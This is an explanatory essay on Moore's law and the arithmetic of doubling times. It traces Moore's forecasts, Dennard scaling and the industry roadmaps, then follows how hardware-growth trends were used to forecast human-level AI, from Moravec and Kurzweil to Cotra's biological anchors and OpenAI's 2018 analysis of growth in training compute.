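# Moore's law and doubling-time claims about AI progress and investment

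## Moore's law and the arithmetic of doubling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady pace, at first every year and later about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, who published the first version in 1965 while directing research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. For half a century it was the standard example of a technology that improves exponentially. Since 2018, people who study artificial intelligence have described their own field in similar terms, estimating how many months it takes for a quantity to double, such as the computation used to train a model, the money companies spend, or the length of the tasks a system can finish.

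Doubling-time claims are easy to repeat, and they change as people repeat them. People turned Moore's forecast about components into one about speed, and they called a rate that had held for six years a law. Moore's law is the best-documented case of an exponential trend that people measured, forecast, worked hard to prolong and then watched slow down.

### What Moore claimed in 1965

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, began his argument with the cost per component. An integrated circuit puts many components (transistors, resistors, diodes) on one piece of silicon in one package. A package costs about the same whether it holds five components or ten, so in simple circuits, doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each. But each extra component is another chance for a defect, and past a certain size, the share of circuits that work (the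 yield) drops fast enough to push the cost per component up again. The cost per component is therefore lowest at an intermediate size, which in 1965 was about 50 components.

Moore forecast the number of components per chip that would give the lowest cost per component. That number had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year", and he expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. He expected the rate to hold in the short term and thought it "a bit more uncertain" after that, though he saw no reason why it should not last ten years.

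Moore had little data. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes an internal Fairchild paper in which he drew a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964. His round numbers also imply two different doubling times. Going from 50 to 1,000 in five years means doubling every 14 months, and going from 1,000 to 65,000 in the next five means doubling every 10 months. The 65,000 does fit sixteen yearly doublings from the single transistor of 1959, since 2^16 is 65,536.

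Moore was nearly right. He had forecast ten doublings in ten years, and the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine.

### Doubling times, growth factors and straight lines

If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it stands at

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

Setting t to 12 gives the growth factor per year, g = 2^(12/T), which is how many times larger the quantity is after one year. Going the other way, from a yearly factor to a doubling time in months,

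T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g,

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. A quantity that grows 2.5x a year therefore doubles every 9.1 months.

| Doubling time | Growth factor per year | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41x | 5.7x | 32x |
| 12 months | 2x | 32x | 1,024x |
| 7 months | 3.3x | 380x | about 145,000x |
| 4 months | 8x | about 33,000x | about 1.1 billion x |
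| 3.4 months | 11.5x | about 205,000x | about 42 billion x |

The first two rows use Moore's own doubling times, the later figure followed by the earlier one, and give growth of 32x and 1,024x over ten years. Several claims about AI fall in the bottom rows, where small differences in doubling time matter far more. Doubling every 3.4 months instead of every 4 gives a result nearly 40 times as large after ten years.

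On an ordinary graph, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then vertical. On a logarithmic axis, multiplying by the same factor always covers the same distance, so 1 to 10 takes up as much space as 10 to 100. Steady doubling therefore appears as a straight line, a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, and a slowdown shows as a bend. A logarithmic axis also makes errors look small. On a chart that covers sixteen doublings from 1959 to 1975, an error of a factor of two in the last point shifts it by one-sixteenth of the chart's height.

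Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. If a quantity is the product of several factors, the doublings in each factor add up to the doublings in the whole. So we can break a straight line on a logarithmic plot into the contributions of each factor.

### The revision of 1975

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the 65,000-fold growth that yearly doubling implied between 1959 and 1975 into three sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines, which pack components closer together, for about 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning that engineers had learned to waste less of the surface on isolation and wiring. These factors equal about 4.3, 5 and 6.6 doublings, which add up to about 16.

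Cleverness had contributed the most, but Moore expected at most another factor of four from it, because the newest memory chip on his chart was already close to the greatest practical density. He saw no comparable limit ahead for chip area or line width. Those two alone had contributed a factor of 640 in sixteen years, which is a doubling about every 21 months. Moore expected roughly a doubling every two years "by the end of the decade".

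The data points in 1975 still lay close to the old line, so simply refitting the curve would have kept the yearly doubling. Moore changed his forecast because he knew which source of growth was running out. The change was large for something people later called a law. Mollick (2006) quotes a description of Moore's law as "the only stable ruler" that companies can rely on, and finds such praise odd for a forecast that Moore revised after a decade.

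### Components, speed and price

In 1965, Moore measured the number of components per chip at which the cost per component was lowest. Few later versions of his law keep that full definition. Intel's *Press Kit* describes the number of transistors on a chip as doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which makes cost a side condition. Economists and journalists often drop cost and count the transistors on the largest processors.

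The best-known popular version of Moore's law, that computers double in power every 18 months, is about performance rather than transistor counts. It goes back to David House, an Intel executive, who reasoned in 1975 that if transistor counts doubled every two years, performance would double somewhat faster, because smaller transistors would also switch faster. His inference was sound as long as smaller transistors did switch faster. But a claim about performance needs its own evidence, since a chip with twice the transistors is faster only if each of them switches faster or designers find a use for the extra ones. A claim about price also needs separate evidence, because the price of a given amount of computation depends on factories, competition and packaging as well as on how many transistors fit on a chip.

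For about thirty years, the physics of small transistors kept the different versions of Moore's law moving together closely enough that mixing them up did little harm.

### Why the doubling lasted

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out how shrinking a MOSFET, the type of transistor that later chips use almost exclusively, affects its speed and power use. Their method divides the voltages and every dimension, including the vertical ones, by a factor κ, and multiplies the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by κ. The current through the transistor and its switching delay then both fall by a factor of κ. Power is voltage times current, so the power per circuit falls by a factor of κ². The area falls by the same factor, so the power per unit of area stays the same.

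To double the number of transistors on a given area, κ must be the square root of 2, about 1.4. Each transistor then switches 1.4 times as fast and takes half the space and half the power, so the full chip gives off no more heat than before. With twice as many transistors switching 1.4 times as fast, the chip has 2.8 times the switching capacity. If that happens every 24 months, capacity doubles about every 16 months, not far from House's 18.

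Dennard and colleagues tested the rules on two sets of real devices, one with insulating layers five times thinner than the other. The two sets of measurements nearly matched once they rescaled the axes by five. They also reported an exception. A transistor still leaks a little current below its switching voltage, and the voltage swing needed to shut off that leakage does not shrink with the device. In 1974 this was mainly a concern for memory chips.

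By the mid-2000s, designers could no longer keep lowering the voltage without letting too much current leak, so heat per unit of area began to rise with density. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that adding transistors without following Dennard's rules will eventually melt the chip, though the rules alone were never sufficient to keep the doubling going. Clock speeds, the main source of faster processors since the mid-1980s, stopped their steady climb around the end of 2004. Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processors on one chip. From then on, Moore's law could be on schedule even though computers had stopped getting faster the way they used to.

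Physics allowed the doubling, but many companies had to carry it out. A chipmaker cannot move to finer lines until other firms sell it the machines that print them, the chemicals those machines need and the instruments that find defects, all at about the same time. The US industry coordinated this work by writing a shared schedule, as Spencer and Seidel (2004) describe in *International Technology Roadmaps*. Moore, by then chairman of Intel, led the technology committee of the Semiconductor Industry Association. In November 1992, about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Irving, Texas, split into eleven working groups, and set out what each technology would have to achieve up to 2007. The plan called for memory chips to go from 16 megabits to 16 gigabits in those fifteen years, and it allotted 35 percent of the cost of processing a wafer (the silicon disc that manufacturers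 cut into chips) to lithography, the printing of the pattern.

The 1994 edition took Moore's law as its central assumption, stated as a fourfold increase in complexity every three years. That is a doubling every 18 months, which is faster than the rate Moore gave in 1975. Spencer and Seidel note that many experts doubted the assumption, but the participants could not agree on how progress would slow, so they planned for no slowdown. Companies then used the document to set their development plans and investment priorities.

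*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history, argues that Moore designed his law to drive development and to sell Fairchild's and Intel's chips. It also argues that he and his associates promoted the law and set up the roadmaps because Intel could only keep the pace if its suppliers kept it too. The roadmap became international in 1998, when Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

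This makes the smoothness of the curve weaker evidence than it looks. The curve is smooth partly because people planned around the forecast, and a company ahead of schedule had less reason to hurry. But the roadmap cannot explain all of the smoothness, because the doubling had already gone on for more than thirty years when the meeting in Texas took place.

Keeping to the schedule also took more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version, which covers 1971 to 2014, they added up research spending by some 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the wage of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, rather than a headcount.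 Other industry-wide measures, which differ in the spending they attribute to Moore's law, give increases between 8x and 26x. At 18x, research effort doubled about every ten years.

For output, they assumed steady growth of 35 percent a year. (This is the two-year doubling expressed as a continuous rate; the year-on-year increase is 41 percent, the 1.41x in the table.) If chips improved more slowly toward the end of the period, output per researcher fell even more steeply than they report.

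Equitable Growth's commentary *Must-Read* objects to this framing. It counts some 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added tens of millions of times as much density as the first, and it sees no reason to expect that to take the same number of people. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", which presumes that a constant percentage is the natural pace of progress. But it doesn't change the measured increase in effort, which is what matters to a forecaster. Density kept growing at a steady rate while the resources behind it grew 18-fold, so anyone extending the trend was implicitly assuming that the resources would keep growing too.

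### How it slowed

There is no agreed date for the end of Moore's law. The regular gains in processor speed ended first, in the mid-2000s. Improvement in energy efficiency slowed at around the same time. Jonathan Koomey had found that computations per unit of energy doubled about every 1.6 years. In 2016, he re-examined the data with Samuel Naffziger and put the doubling time after 2000 at about 2.6 years. Over a decade, the slower rate yields roughly a 14x improvement instead of 80x.

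Transistor density kept doubling on schedule for longer, but microprocessor designers date an industry-wide slowdown to about 2010. MIT Technology Review reported that Intel then moved its 10-nanometer generation from 2016 to late 2017 and decided to leave longer gaps between later generations. In *The chips are down for Moore’s law*, published in *Nature* in February 2016, the science journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop wrote that the doubling had "already started to falter" because of heat, a passage repeated in HPCwire's *More Doom and Gloom on Moore’s Law…Sort of* (2016). Waldrop also wrote that the industry would soon stop pursuing Moore's law, and the international roadmap ended that year.

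Part of the reason was that each generation needed a more expensive factory, and fewer companies could pay for one. Communications of the ACM reported four major manufacturers worldwide, down from nearly two dozen two decades earlier. With so few firms still making the most advanced chips, there was less to coordinate through a common industry schedule.

Chips have kept improving, but industry leaders have disagreed about whether Moore's law still holds. In 2019 TSMC and Samsung, the leading manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea, still claimed to be keeping pace with it. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, considered the law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, disagreed. Some of that disagreement is about what the law means, since transistor counts can keep rising after the cost of each transistor stops falling as fast as it did. The price of computing power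 is different from both, and for AI chips since 2023 it has to be measured separately.

### Compute, FLOP and training

The AI versions of Moore's law mostly concern *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that a computation uses. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A FLOP count is a total, while FLOP per second, which many writers confusingly shorten to FLOPS, is a rate.

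An AI model uses compute in two stages, training and inference. During training, the model's internal numbers are adjusted repeatedly using data. During inference, the trained model uses those numbers to answer requests. A training run happens once, while the compute used for inference adds up with every request. The term *training compute* excludes the compute used for inference.

An imaginary training run uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its training compute is the product of these four quantities, about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer who wants twice as much can buy twice as many chips, run them for twice as long, keep them busier, or wait for chips that are twice as fast. Only the last option has much to do with Moore's law. The doublings from each source add up to the total, so a claim that training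 compute doubles every few months should be examined the way Moore examined his own curve in 1975, by asking how many of the doublings come from each source and which source will run out first.

### What an analogy with Moore's law borrows

Moore's law has been three different things, and people who compare AI to it usually have only one of them in mind.

Moore's law was an observed regularity, a line through five points that later points also fit. A doubling time fitted to AI models plotted by date likewise describes the years in the data. Whether it will describe later years depends on causes that the plot leaves out, which is why Moore could predict a bend while his points were still on the line.

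Under Moore's law, transistors also became cheaper as they shrank, so a customer could buy twice as many for about the same money. The lower price attracted new buyers, whose purchases funded the next round of improvements. A trend that comes from higher spending does not fund itself in this way. If training compute doubles because a company buys twice as many chips at the same price, the bill doubles too, and the trend can last only as long as someone is able and willing to pay.

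By 1992 at the latest, Moore's law was also a coordination target, which set dates by which toolmakers and chip designers in different countries expected each other to be ready. An AI trend becomes a similar target once companies order chips and build data centers on the expectation that it will continue. Their orders then help it continue, for as long as the companies can afford to keep to the schedule.

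## Forecasts of human-level AI built on hardware growth, 1988 to 2020

Long before anyone plotted the training compute of AI models, a few researchers used the falling price of computation to forecast when machines would match human intelligence. They estimated how many operations per second it takes to do what a human brain does, then extended the hardware trend to find the year when an affordable machine would reach that speed. Bostrom (1998) used this method in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

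The date comes from a short formula. If matching the brain takes C operations per second, an affordable machine performs C₀ today, and that figure doubles every T years, then the wait in years is

T × log₂(C / C₀).

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of C, the estimate of the brain's computing power, so even a large error in C has a limited effect. Underestimating C a thousandfold makes the forecast ten doublings too early, which is ten years if hardware doubles every year. An error in T, the doubling time, changes the whole wait in proportion. Over 30 doublings, a six-month error in T moves the date by 15 years.

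The formula does not account for software. Hardware growth can be used to date the arrival of human-level AI only if the software is ready by the time the hardware is, and the forecasters had different reasons for expecting that it would be.

### The retina as a yardstick

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early forecast of this kind and revised it for three decades. In the early 1970s he was working on stereo vision and found his laboratory's mainframe far too slow even for that. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he compared switching operations in the brain with switching in circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. He thought an Apollo-scale effort could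 reach that speed in ten years. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1970s essay, he suggested that machines might equal humans "perhaps by the next decade".

For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, because engineers had already reproduced what it does. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives a later version of the calculation. The retina handles about ten images per second, each with a million points, and detects edges and motion at every point. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which brings the estimate for the whole brain to 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million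 MIPS. In the book, he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13 instructions per second.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that a chess champion could apply a thirtieth of their brainpower to the game. This is weak support for the estimate because no independent evidence establishes that fraction.

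Hans Moravec forecast when enough computing to match a human brain would become affordable, because he reasoned that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when people were plentiful. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected $10 million supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to do so by 2030. In 1998 he raised the requirement tenfold but still expected home computers to meet it before 2030, because costs had fallen faster in the 1990s. By his figures, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) in 1990, which left 26.6 doublings to reach the new requirement. These would finish in 2030 if each took 18 months, the pace he gave for the 1980s, around 2017 at the 12 months he saw in the late 1990s, or in 2043 at the two years of the early postwar decades.

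The hardware forecast has held up well. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a cluster that ran at over 10 trillion operations per second and cost about $6 million, so the supercomputer in the book arrived six years early. For home computers, Nvidia launched its GeForce RTX 5080 graphics card at $999 in January 2025 and rates it at about 56 trillion FLOP per second at standard precision. If one FLOP counts as one of Moravec's instructions, that is about half the speed he forecast, five years before his deadline.

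Moravec expected intelligence to follow because he thought AI had lacked computing power. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, computers in general became a hundred thousand times as powerful, while AI researchers, on shrinking budgets, bought ever cheaper machines and stayed at about 1 MIPS. Once their machines began to double in power each year, robots drove across the country and programs learned to read text. This correlation covers less than a decade, but later experience has supported it. He also expected large computers "at the factory" to do the learning and smaller ones to run copies of the result, which is close to how companies now train and deploy models. He underestimated the budget, as companies proved willing to spend far more than $20 million on a single system because one trained model can serve millions of people.

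In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec expected machines with 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after he expected them to be cheap. People who quote only his hardware date tend to omit this gap.

### A growth rate that itself grows

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil thought that even assuming a steady doubling was too cautious. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy for 49 well-known machines, starting with the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census. The points curved upward on a logarithmic axis because computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

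Kurzweil counted integrated circuits, the technology Moore's law describes, as the fifth to continue the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off, and a new one replaces it as its progress slows. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

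He backed the curve with a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and let the power of a computer at a fixed price be proportional to W. If people gain knowledge in proportion to the total computing power they buy, which is spending N times power per dollar, then

dW/dt = k × N × W,

where k is a constant. With constant spending, W grows exponentially. With exponentially growing spending, the growth rate k × N also grows exponentially, and the result is what Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. (The solution he prints has an exponent proportional to t², which grows more slowly than his equations imply.) The curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential:

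calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The doubling time along this curve falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This is 200 times Moravec's figure, yet Kurzweil's date for when $1,000 would buy that much computing was earlier, around 2023, because the faster growth more than made up for nearly eight extra doublings. In the appendix to a later book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he lowered the estimate to 10^16, which moves the date on the 2001 curve by less than a year.

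Kurzweil's date for the hardware has passed, and the hardware did not arrive. Nvidia's $999 card falls short of 2 × 10^16 operations per second by a factor of more than 300. Even by the company's most generous count, about 1.8 × 10^15 at very low precision, the shortfall is a factor of 11. The bend in the data was probably real, since Moravec also saw one in a set of 150 computers. But Kurzweil extended it just before the mid-2000s, when smaller transistors stopped bringing the old gains in speed. New designs kept price-performance (computing power bought per dollar) growing, as he expected, but not at an ever faster rate.

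Kurzweil called brain-level hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level AI. He expected the software to come mainly from scanning brains in detail and copying their design, with robots the size of blood cells doing the scanning by 2030. Developers have instead got their results by training networks on large amounts of data. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction, still open, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and describes his claim that the exponential trend makes what follows inevitable. A fitted curve cannot show that an outcome is inevitable, and this one has already proved wrong. If 2029 turns out to be about right, it will be for reasons other than the price of brain-level computing.

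### Three growth rates instead of one

Ajeya Cotra (2020), then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reworked the argument in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra tried to forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the compute needed to run a brain-like program, whereas Cotra estimated the much larger amount needed to train one. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, says this approach is appealing because, if compute is the main bottleneck, forecasters can use a measurable quantity in place of the vague question of when AI will be good enough.

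Ajeya Cotra used six "anchors" to estimate the training compute that transformative AI (TAI) would need with the methods of 2020. One is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and another is the computation performed by all nervous systems over evolutionary history. Others are based on training a network about as powerful as the brain, and the compute needed depends on whether the network must act for seconds or for years before learning how well it did. She gave the anchors 90 percent of the weight and kept 10 percent for the possibility that they are all too low. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that the resulting distribution spans over 20 orders of magnitude, and that she put most of her time into it and relatively little into the growth rates.

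Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the three rates Cotra assumed. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, double every two years until 2040, and then slow toward a cap of 1 percent of GDP. Algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. These inputs gave a chance of about 8 percent that enough compute would be available by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra's own median for transformative AI was 2050, and in August 2022 she moved it to 2040.

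Hadshar compares Cotra's inputs with answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The superforecasters, people with strong records in such contests, expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double every 8.4 years. Using their answers in Cotra's model moves the median forecast to about 2090. They also expected the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 to use $35 million of compute, but estimates of actual costs had passed that figure by 2023. Cotra's forecast, made two years before the tournament, also proved too slow, but by less than theirs.

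### The same method with faster rates

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, the writer Scott Alexander judges that Cotra's report was close on spending and the price of compute but badly wrong on algorithms. She expected algorithmic gains of about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI estimates 200 percent, or 3.0x. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers can't directly optimize for something nobody has built. Alexander points to later findings that gains are much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the 2012 benchmark was easy by then.

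The model's forecast depends heavily on its assumed growth rates. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train, and Alexander uses a round figure of twelve orders of magnitude for the remaining gap. Closing it would take 39.9 doublings of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's price trend contributes 0.40 doublings a year, spending 0.50, and algorithms, at the middle of her range, 0.36, for a total of 1.26 doublings a year, or 2.4x. Alexander cites observed rates from Epoch of 3.6x a year for compute and 3.0x for algorithms, or about 10.7x combined.

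| Rates | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates | 2.4x | 31.5 | 2051 |
| Observed compute, Cotra's algorithms | 4.6x | 18.0 | 2038 |
| Cotra's compute, observed algorithms | 5.6x | 16.0 | 2036 |
| Observed rates for both | 10.7x | 11.7 | 2031 |

The forecast date moves by twenty years even though the required computing power stays the same. Raising that requirement a thousandfold would add eight years at Cotra's growth rates and less than three at the observed rates.

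Cotra's compute forecast looks worse in the table than in Alexander's assessment. Correcting only the algorithms brings the date forward by 15 years, and correcting only the compute brings it forward by almost as much, 13 years. The table and Alexander differ because they use different numbers of Cotra's. Alexander puts her expected growth in effective compute at 3.6x a year, which is higher than the product of her long-run rates, perhaps because he includes the steep rise in spending she expected before 2025. At 3.6x a year, the date would be 2041.

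The 2031 date also assumes that the observed rates last until then, although much of the growth in compute has come from spending. The full model would not give exactly these years, because it averages over many requirements and lets spending slow. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, a more elaborate successor, adds the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. Alexander reports that John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model with Epoch's figures moved its forecast to 2030, close to the 2031 date. Faster growth explains only part of that shift, because Crox also raised the estimate of how much AI research existing systems could automate.

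Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist drew attention to the admission at the time. Alexander quotes a more technical criticism from Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Hobbhahn argued that the model was overconfident because Cotra used a wide distribution for the requirement but single fixed values for important growth rates. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

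### Whether brain compute can date the software

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thought that better estimates of growth rates would not make hardware-based forecasts reliable. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay written largely as imaginary dialogues, he argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is very weak evidence of how much the other needs. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI should have arrived once computers could draw 20 watts. In his view, how much compute AI needs depends on how well people understand the problem. With poor enough methods, they might need vastly more than a brain uses, and each new idea can cut the amount by a factor that can't be predicted from hardware trends.

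He also notes how far the anchor had drifted. Moravec had used the computation of one brain, while Cotra's proposal came to some ten trillion times as much. If biology allows both, it constrains the answer very little. (Yudkowsky is less fair to Moravec himself, whose imaginary double projects human-level AI for about 2010. In the book, that was the date for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer.)

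Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied on its behalf in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful for bounding the date. He argued that if training a very large network with known methods would eventually work, the year when someone can afford it is roughly the latest plausible date, and better methods would only make it earlier. Yudkowsky had anticipated this defense. He argued that if everyone knows an estimate errs on the late side, they should move it earlier until they no longer know which way it errs. He also argued that if ignorance makes AI require more computation than the anchors allow, a distribution centered on 2050 isn't an upper bound either.

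The evidence so far suggests that Yudkowsky was right to expect shorter timelines than Cotra did, but that she was right about what would drive progress. His expectation rested partly on the idea that people would find a new paradigm if the current one was going to take until the 2050s. Alexander sees no such paradigm as of early 2026. Progress has come from more compute and steadily better algorithms, the quantities Cotra tracked, and they grew faster than she assumed.

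None of this settles whether the brain was a good basis for estimating how much compute human-level AI would need. Alexander counts it in the model's favor that the corrected version gives about 2030, which "matches the current vibes", but that only shows that it agrees with other forecasts, some of them by people who learned to think about the question from Cotra's report. Experience has tested the growth rates, but the requirement of about 10^35 FLOP remains a guess until an AI system meets her definition and someone can count the compute that went into it.

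## Doubling times for training compute, 2018 to 2026

*AI and compute* (2018), an OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. This was far faster than the long-run growth rates Cotra assumed in her report two years later. The post compared the total increase, more than 300,000-fold, with the 7-fold increase that Moore's law would have produced over the same period.

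OpenAI's post originally gave slightly different numbers, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reproduces. In that version, training compute doubled every 3.5 months, while Moore's law, with an 18-month doubling time, would have brought a 12-fold increase. OpenAI later replaced this popular version of Moore's law with Moore's own two-year doubling time, which widened the contrast by a factor of 1.7, although the figure for AI hardly changed.

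### Fifteen training runs

Amodei and Hernandez plotted fifteen systems. The first was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew researchers to deep learning in 2012. The last were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which Google's laboratory DeepMind trained in 2017 to master board games by playing against themselves. They chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. In an appendix, they list important results that they left out of the trend for using little compute. One is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind later language models. Training the paper's model took about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute.

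They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Where a paper described the network fully, they counted operations:

training compute = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data.

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations, and the factor of 3 covers running the network forward and backward to adjust it. Where a paper gave too little detail, compute was estimated from the chips and training time instead, usually assuming 33 percent utilization. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics cards for five to six days, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

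"AI and Compute" gives estimates intended to be accurate within a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough to calculate a doubling time, because a 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings. If the estimate at one end were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time would still be between 3.1 and 3.7 months. The choice of systems and years was a much bigger source of uncertainty.

In 2019 OpenAI added older systems to its analysis, going back to the perceptron of 1959, and found that training compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. After 2012 compute grew mainly because researchers found ways to train on more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Amodei and Hernandez expected this growth to be possible "for several more years", since the hardware for the largest runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI leader,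 told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware technology.

### The first critics

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long budgets could keep up with the growth in training compute. He put the computing cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including trial runs. The largest experiments were using ten times as much compute every year, while the price of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A company that could spend $20 billion on one experiment, roughly a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could keep up for 5 to 6 years if it spent 1 percent of GDP, the share it spent at the peak of the Manhattan Project. An error in Carey's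 formula makes these limits up to half a year too long. Specialized chips that made compute another thousand times cheaper would add only 3 to 4 years. He concluded that the trend had at most ten years left.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel argued that OpenAI's data could just as easily mean that very capable AI was further away than people had thought, not closer, as many readers of OpenAI's post had concluded. If people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had also overestimated how much progress each increase produced. By OpenAI's own comparison, the progress from 2012 to 2017 had taken about 18 doublings rather than the three that Moore's law would have supplied, so each doubling might have contributed about a sixth as much as people had assumed. Since such growth could not last, Garfinkel thought progress would soon slow and leave people underwhelmed.

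Garfinkel considered this the default reading because people in other fields treat fast-rising research costs as bad news. Drug companies, for instance, spend ever more on research without finding drugs any faster. He allowed that faster growth does bring human-level AI closer if reaching it takes a certain amount of compute and that amount is nearly sufficient on its own. But he doubted that anyone could make every step of that argument convincing.

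His arithmetic is hard to fault, and growth in the largest runs slowed almost immediately. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling in the nearly three years since the post. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. But developers had moved large-scale training from board games to language, where earlier models had been small, so compute for language models was growing quickly even though the overall record barely rose.

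The record also stalled long before spending came near Carey's limits, which he described as upper bounds. GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million to train, whereas Carey thought a company might spend $20 billion.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the cost calculation. Renting Google's AI chips cost about $450 per petaflop/s-day. On OpenAI's trendline, the largest training run would have reached just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021 and cost more than $450 million. By May 2023 the largest run would have cost $13.25 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 more than the whole US GDP. Cheaper chips would have delayed the point at which the cost passed GDP only slightly, by five months if compute per dollar doubled every four years and by eleven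 months if it doubled every two.

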